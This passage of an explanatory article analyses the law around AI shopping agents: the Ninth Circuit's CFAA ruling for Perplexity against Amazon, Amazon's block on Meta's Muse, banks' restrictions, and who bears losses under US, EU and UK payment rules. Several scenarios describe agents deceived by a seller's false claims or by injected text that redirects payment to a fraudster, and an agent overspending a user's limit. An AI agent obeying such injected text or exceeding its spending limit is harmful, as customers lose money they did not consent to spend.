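On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. The judges therefore had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. They looked at what happens when someone asks the Assistant to find a product:

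1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which sends any further requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this process. The court took much of this account from a brief by the digital rights group EFF and several other organisations.

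That left the possibility that Perplexity was accessing Amazon through the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies. In their opinion, the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They decided that the customer uses this tool to enter Amazon's system. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the judges did not consider that enough to count as entry.

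In an older case, the Ninth Circuit held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. In another, a court refused to hold BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension did, but with both, the company's own servers had no direct contact with the website. Ropes & Gray explains that the judges treated this as decisive.

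The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make criminals of customers who let an agent shop for them. The CFAA is a criminal statute, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

An injunction also requires evidence of harm that money cannot repair. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court found the evidence for this weak and abstract, according to Cooley. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince the court either. The court ruled on the evidence Amazon had submitted by then and did not test how the Assistant handles a hostile listing.

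The ruling depends heavily on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, its computers would contact Amazon directly and the result might be different, even if the customer gave the same instruction and Amazon received the same clicks. The law firm WSGR therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the websites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but it makes security harder because shops have the most trouble telling an agent from the customer when it works in the customer's own browser session.

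### What Amazon can still do

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Amazon argued that the ruling weakened websites' control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

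The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how those servers communicate, because the August ruling was based on that. The ruling was also only a prediction about who would win, so the hacking claims could be revived if the facts turn out differently.

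The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). WSGR mentions possible claims for interference with property, interference with contracts, and bypassing digital locks. Claims like these can succeed even when a CFAA claim fails. LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended when hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban, as Ropes & Gray recounts.

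In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. But Amazon's customers accept those terms when they open accounts. To win a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them. To win an interference claim, it would have to show that Perplexity had wrongly led customers to break them. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could instead pursue the users. He worries that people could incur serious legal liability just by visiting a website without checking its terms, but he also sees why the law might support a shop that has clearly barred agents.

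The ruling does not require websites to let agents in. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users now see a message that continued access by an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, complaints similar to those it made against Comet. According to Constantin, Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use these details without seeing them. That would make it harder for a malicious web page to extract a password from Muse, but it would not prevent Muse from misusing an account it was logged in to.

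### Banks set conditions

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other banks warned that shopping agents increase the risk of scams, fraud and loss of privacy. One of their principles is that companies should disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction. Disclosure seems worth adopting even if the banks have overstated the danger, because it would let a bank score agents' payments separately, count the losses and find the right records when a customer complains.

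Banks have good reason to be cautious because they refund many fraudulent payments, but their interests go beyond fraud. Disclosure would cost shops and AI companies money, while the savings would go mostly to banks. Rules designed around cards and bank accounts would also favour those payment methods over stablecoins.

Royal Bank of Canada went further in October and decided to block third-party personal agents, meaning assistants that customers get from companies other than the bank. Such a ban protects customers who would otherwise give an assistant their banking password. It also saves the bank from working out, after a loss, whether the customer or her assistant made a payment. But it is hard to enforce against an agent that looks like the customer, so it will tend to exclude developers who identify their agents honestly. Agents kept out of online banking could also still pay shops with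 a saved card. Any bank that offers its own assistant gains from excluding competitors, whatever its reasons for the ban.

Consumers' fears are part of the case for such restrictions, but surveys of those fears are weak evidence of the risk. Few people have let an agent pay for anything, so most respondents can only say what they expect. Their answers probably also depend on how the question is worded. Someone who would refuse to "let an AI spend your money" might let an assistant reorder printer ink for up to £20, with free returns.

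People also tend to fear losses they would notice, such as a stolen card. A survey would miss overpayments that customers never discover, like those in Project Deal.

Shoppers' behavior is better evidence of their caution than their survey answers. On Black Friday, far more shoppers used AI to choose products than let an agent place the order. This may be because people do not trust agents with money, but it could equally be because many shops don't accept agents' orders.

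### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Under payment law, who bears a loss depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank usually bears most of the loss if a thief made the payment, but a customer who made it and regrets it has to take the matter up with the seller. An agent's mistake can fit neither case, because the customer authorised the agent but not the specific purchase.

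In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates, without actual authority and without any benefit to her. But if she has given someone her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells her bank otherwise.

Lawyers can apply this to an agent in two ways. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held for Comet, the consumer initiated the transfer herself. If the agent acts for its developer, she gave the developer access, and the exception applies. Under either reading, she bears the loss. The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to computer access, so the ruling does not bind a court interpreting Regulation E. The judges also noted "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for agents.

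EU law asks whether the payer consented to the payment in the form she had agreed with her bank. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) contains this rule, and the UK has kept much the same one. For the four most likely kinds of failure, the outcomes would probably be these:

| What went wrong | US debit card or bank account | EU and UK | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The shopper pays, unless the shop accepts returns | The shopper can usually return goods within 14 days | Whether the developer owes her anything |
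| A seller deceived the agent | The shopper pays, unless she wins a dispute with the seller | The same, with extra protection for some UK purchases | Whether a payment redirected by injected text is authorised |
| A thief stole the agent's credentials | The bank pays nearly everything if she reports it promptly | The bank pays nearly everything, unless she was grossly negligent | Whether giving an agent her password is gross negligence |
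| The agent exceeded its limit | The shopper pays, if only the agent knew the limit | It depends on how she gave consent | What happens if the bank could see the limit |

**The agent misread the request.** A shopper wanted a British size 8 shoe and the agent ordered an American 8. The order is probably binding, because nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviews the deal. The payment was authorised, so the bank owes no refund. In Europe she can still return the shoes, because consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though she may have to pay the return postage. In the US she depends on the shop's returns policy. The European right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so a traveller whose agent picked the wrong weekend could lose the whole price. She might try to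 recover it from the agent's developer, but developers' terms commonly limit their liability.

**A seller deceived the agent.** Suppose a shop falsely tells the assistant that the £90 pair has sold out, and it buys the £112 pair. Card networks let customers dispute a purchase when goods never arrive or don't match their description. These shoes arrived as described, and the lie was about another pair, so the usual dispute categories fit poorly. The shopper could accuse the seller of misrepresentation. In the UK, if she paid by credit card, she could also bring that claim against the card issuer, because the law makes issuers jointly liable for purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. She would have to find out about the £90 pair before making either claim.

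A seller may still be liable for a false statement made by its own AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but few courts would probably accept that argument.

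The law is less clear when injected text makes the agent pay a fraudster's account. The official commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricked the consumer into handing over her means of access. Here the fraudster never obtains the means of access, but uses the injected text to direct the software that has it. A court could compare this to malware that takes over a customer's banking session, which would favour the consumer, or to a customer who is talked into making a payment, which would favour the bank. UK banks must refund most victims who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, but it is not settled whether this applies when the fraudster manipulated only the agent.

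**A thief stole the agent's credentials.** This is the customer's strongest case, since she never gave the thief access. Under Regulation E, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of its appearing on a statement. The limit is €50 in the EU and £35 in the UK, and she owes nothing in either place if she could not have noticed the theft in time. She would therefore owe nothing there if the thief took the token from the developer's servers, as happened with Drift's tokens.

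In Europe, customers bear the whole loss from an unauthorised payment if they were grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that typing a password into an unknown AI assistant was grossly negligent. But if the bank did not ask for strong customer authentication, it generally has to refund even a grossly negligent customer, unless she committed fraud.

**The agent exceeded its limit.** An American shopper tells her assistant to spend at most $120, and it spends $180. The commentary on Regulation E covers a similar case, in which a consumer gives her card to a relative who spends more than she allowed. The consumer is fully liable unless she had already told the bank that the relative was no longer authorized to use the card. A limit the shopper set only in a chat with her assistant therefore gives her little protection in a dispute with the bank. Cancelling the assistant's access in its own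 settings may not be enough either, because she has to notify the bank. Even then, the bank can act on the notice only if it can tell the assistant's payments from hers.

Her case is stronger if the bank could read the limit, as it can in an AP2 mandate. She could then argue that she never consented to £180 and that the bank knew it. For card payments, PSD2 also lets a payer claim a refund within eight weeks if her authorization did not state an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A £180 charge under a £120 limit seems to qualify, but a £119 charge for shoes worth £50 probably doesn't.

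US law protects credit card customers somewhat more than debit card customers. A credit card customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and she can dispute a charge for goods that the seller did not deliver as agreed. But the law also counts use as authorised if whoever used the card appeared to have authority, as an AI assistant with her card details and a history of approved purchases would.

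Under these rules, a customer would get back close to 100% of the money after a promptly reported theft, but an American might get nothing back if her assistant overspent from her bank account on something she couldn't return. The sceptics assumed 80% in their example.

### What a signed record does in a dispute

Under US and EU law, when a customer denies making a payment, the bank has to prove that she authorised it. A signed mandate makes this easier to prove, but it can also help the customer. If the mandate allows £120 and the shop charged £180, she can show the discrepancy in minutes. If the signature came from a key on a phone she never owned, that supports her claim of theft.

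How much a signature proves depends on the alternative. Let R be a valid signed record, and compare an ordinary purchase with some other explanation. The record multiplies the odds in favour of the ordinary purchase by

P(R | ordinary purchase) / P(R | other explanation).

Suppose an ordinary purchase always produces a valid record, but only 1% of thefts do. A valid record then multiplies the odds of an ordinary purchase versus theft by 100. It barely changes the odds of an ordinary purchase versus one in which someone deceived the customer or her agent, because a deceived customer also signs.

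A bank or shop may still use the same record to answer both complaints. In the AP2 camera demonstration, a misleading screen led a user who wanted to spend $50 to approve $80. Without a mandate, she could have said that she never agreed to $80, but the mandate gives the merchant her signature. Her original request for a $50 camera exists only in a chat log that the assistant's developer controls.

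Under PSD2, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument is not necessarily enough by itself to prove that the payer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. This helps a customer who says she never approved the payment more than one who approved it because of a misleading screen.

She would be better protected if the dispute file also contained her original request, the listing her agent read and an image of the screen she approved. The developer and the shop hold most of this material, and her complaint may be against either of them. A rule could require them to keep it for as long as a customer can dispute the payment, and let an adjudicator draw conclusions against whoever fails to produce it. That would mean storing people's conversations with their assistants for months, including much that is unrelated to the purchase. Developers could reduce the intrusion by saving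 only the messages that led to a purchase, but they would then decide which messages are available as evidence.
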